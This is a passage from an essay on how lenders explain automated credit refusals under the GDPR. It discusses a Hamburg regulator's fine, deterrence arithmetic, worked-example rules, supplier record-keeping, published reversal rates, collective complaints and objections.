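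But the reasons have changed. Under the March model, which made the decision, the applicant lost 45 points for missed payments and 30 for debt, compared with the average applicant. Under the May model, the applicant loses 30 for missed payments and 42 for debt. The bank therefore writes that the debt mattered most and that owing €3,000 less would have been enough, when the March model would have required €4,000 less. The explanation is false, although the bank sent it in good faith and every figure in it is correct for the May model.

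### A fine in Hamburg

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused several people's credit card applications despite their good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not meet its duties to inform them.

The company had answered the applicants, but HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the regulator's annual report, says the answers were so general that the applicants couldn't follow the decisions. Like the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, the report calls for a general explanation of the criteria at the start and, on request, the decisive factors in the person's own case. It adds that companies need the resources to explain individual cases in a way that suits the recipient.

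During the proceedings, the company worked hard to improve its process. It worked with the regulator on new wording for its refusals, to make the decisions understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. The regulator substantially reduced the fine because of this cooperation, and the company accepted the fine.

This is probably the clearest example so far of a regulator treating an uninformative answer as a breach and getting it replaced. It also weakens the claim that trade secrets prevent a company from giving a useful explanation. However, neither document names the company, gives the number of complaints or prints the new wording. Nobody has reported whether later applicants understood their letters better.

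### Do fines work?

A single case can't show whether fines deter other companies, but simple arithmetic suggests their effect is limited. Suppose better letters would cost a bank €30,000 a year. A bank that cares only about avoiding a €492,000 fine will pay for them if it thinks the yearly chance of that fine is above about 6%. For most banks the chance is surely lower. Hamburg's regulator concluded only 15 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025, mainly over unlawful advertising and employees who looked up people's data without a work reason. If the fine were as large as Uber's, the same spending would be worthwhile at a yearly chance of 1 in 27,500, though a small lender could never receive a fine that large.

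Waldman accepts that the threat of large fines gets executives' attention, but he worries that it makes them focus on the fine. The effect of a fine therefore depends on what the regulator checks. The Hamburg regulator asked whether applicants could follow the decision, so the way to avoid another fine was to write an explanation they could follow. If it had counted the required elements instead, fear of a fine might have produced the fourteen-page annex.

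### Rules with worked examples

A regulator can avoid some of the weaknesses that Edelman and McBarnet describe by stating a rule's purpose and adding examples. The rule might require a letter that lets applicants find a wrong fact and see whether it affected the decision, with three examples of letters that achieve this and three that don't. The stated purpose makes it harder to defend a letter that follows the rule's wording but is useless to the applicant, and an honest bank can learn from the examples what to write. The regulator can add a new example when someone finds a new way round the rule.

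The evidence for this is indirect. The agreed wording in Hamburg suggests that a regulator and a company can produce a usable example together, but other companies can't learn from it unless someone publishes it. In the harassment case from 2000, the employer's complaint procedure violated the federal equality agency's guidelines on effective procedures, but the court dismissed the guidelines as non-binding. The American circulars on credit refusals were also only guidance, and a new administration could withdraw them in a day. Examples in the regulation itself will last longer, but the regulator can't update them as quickly.

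### Contracts with suppliers

A bank can require its supplier to record, for every decision, the model version, the inputs, the threshold and each input's share of the score. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice before an update and to answer questions within ten days, which leaves the bank time to meet the GDPR's one-month deadline. If the supplier keeps a working copy of each old version, the bank can test counterfactuals on the model that made the decision.

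No study appears to have measured whether such contracts improve explanations, and a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get them. For a simple scoring model, an easier solution is for the lender to save the calculation when it makes the decision. At a few kilobytes per application, 10,000 refusals would take up well under 100 megabytes. This doesn't work as well for a language model, which has no short list of points added and subtracted.

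### Publishing how often decisions change

Regulators could require banks to publish how many refusals people challenge and how many the bank reverses. These figures are cheap to collect but easy to misread. In an invented example, two banks each refuse 10,000 people:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 100 | 500 |
| Reversals | 60 | 100 |
| Share of challenges that succeed | 60% | 20% |
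| Share of all refusals reversed | 0.6% | 1% |

Bank A may be unusually fair to people who complain, or its letters may be so poor that only people with an obvious case complain. If a random check finds that each bank wrongly refused 300 people, and all the reversals were correct, then bank A corrected 20% of its mistakes and bank B corrected a third. Without that check, a reader can't tell which bank is doing better. Publication would also need to use common definitions and be compulsory, because New York's employers had good reason not to publish unflattering bias audits.

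There seems to be no direct evidence on whether publishing such figures improves explanations. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues gives a partial answer. It found that plans with concrete goals and timetables for which employers were accountable increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A published reversal rate is more like those plans than like the training, provided that someone acts on a bad figure.

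### Complaining together

A person who gets a vague letter can't tell whether the bank was careless once or sends the same sentence to everyone until they compare it with other people's letters. The Hamburg case arose from several complaints, and in the Uber case an organisation complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, so that they don't each have to do the legal work.

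American court data suggest the same. Krieger and colleagues estimate that an employee with a 43% chance of winning something alone would have had about a 75% chance in a class action. This may be partly because lawyers bring class actions only when the evidence is good. Class actions also made up only about 9% of the sample, and the estimate for cases that employers tried to win without a trial is too imprecise to confirm the effect.

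Collective complaints can also reach people for whom an individual right is of little use because they don't know that software has scored them. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes complaints by the campaign group noyb about the credit agency CRIF. The group alleges that many people are unaware of the scoring and that explanations of it are often cursory.

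Saving the calculation seems the best place to start, because most of the other remedies depend on it. Without that record, a bank can't fill in a model letter truthfully, an appeals officer can't tell whether an error mattered, and a regulator can't check the stated reason. But a record doesn't make anyone write a clear letter. A regulator that reads the letters probably does more to make them clear than any other remedy here, and collective complaints are the easiest way to bring them to its attention.

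### Objections

Businesses can fairly complain that a purpose-based rule leaves them unsure how to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that this year's amendments mostly provided more time. Yet Article 15 of the GDPR is already an open standard, so adding examples would reduce the uncertainty. The difficulty is deciding how much protection a bank should get for following one. If copying an example guarantees compliance, banks will copy it even where it doesn't fit, and copying will become another form of symbolic compliance. Although it would give banks less certainty than they would like, it would be better to presume that a bank following the example has complied, but let an applicant show that the letter was useless in their case.

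Large firms also bear these costs more easily because they can spread the cost of new letters over more customers, negotiate with suppliers and employ people who know the regulator. A regulator could offer small lenders free templates and standard contract terms. Copying templates can also spread bad practice, so the regulator should test them on readers first.

The most serious objection is that some decisions are wrong however well the organisation explains them. ZDNET's review of Waldman's later book points out that a right to understand a decision doesn't undo the harm to people whose lives an algorithm has damaged. Waldman favours outright bans for some uses, such as facial recognition. Credit law already contains limits of this kind. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess creditworthiness. A lender that used such data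 could explain clearly how it did so, but the applicant would still be better off if the lender hadn't used it.

Limits on data and explanations also support each other. A ban on using certain data does little if nobody can find out what the lender used. A letter that lists every fact the lender used makes a breach much easier to spot, unless the lender uses a proxy for the forbidden data.
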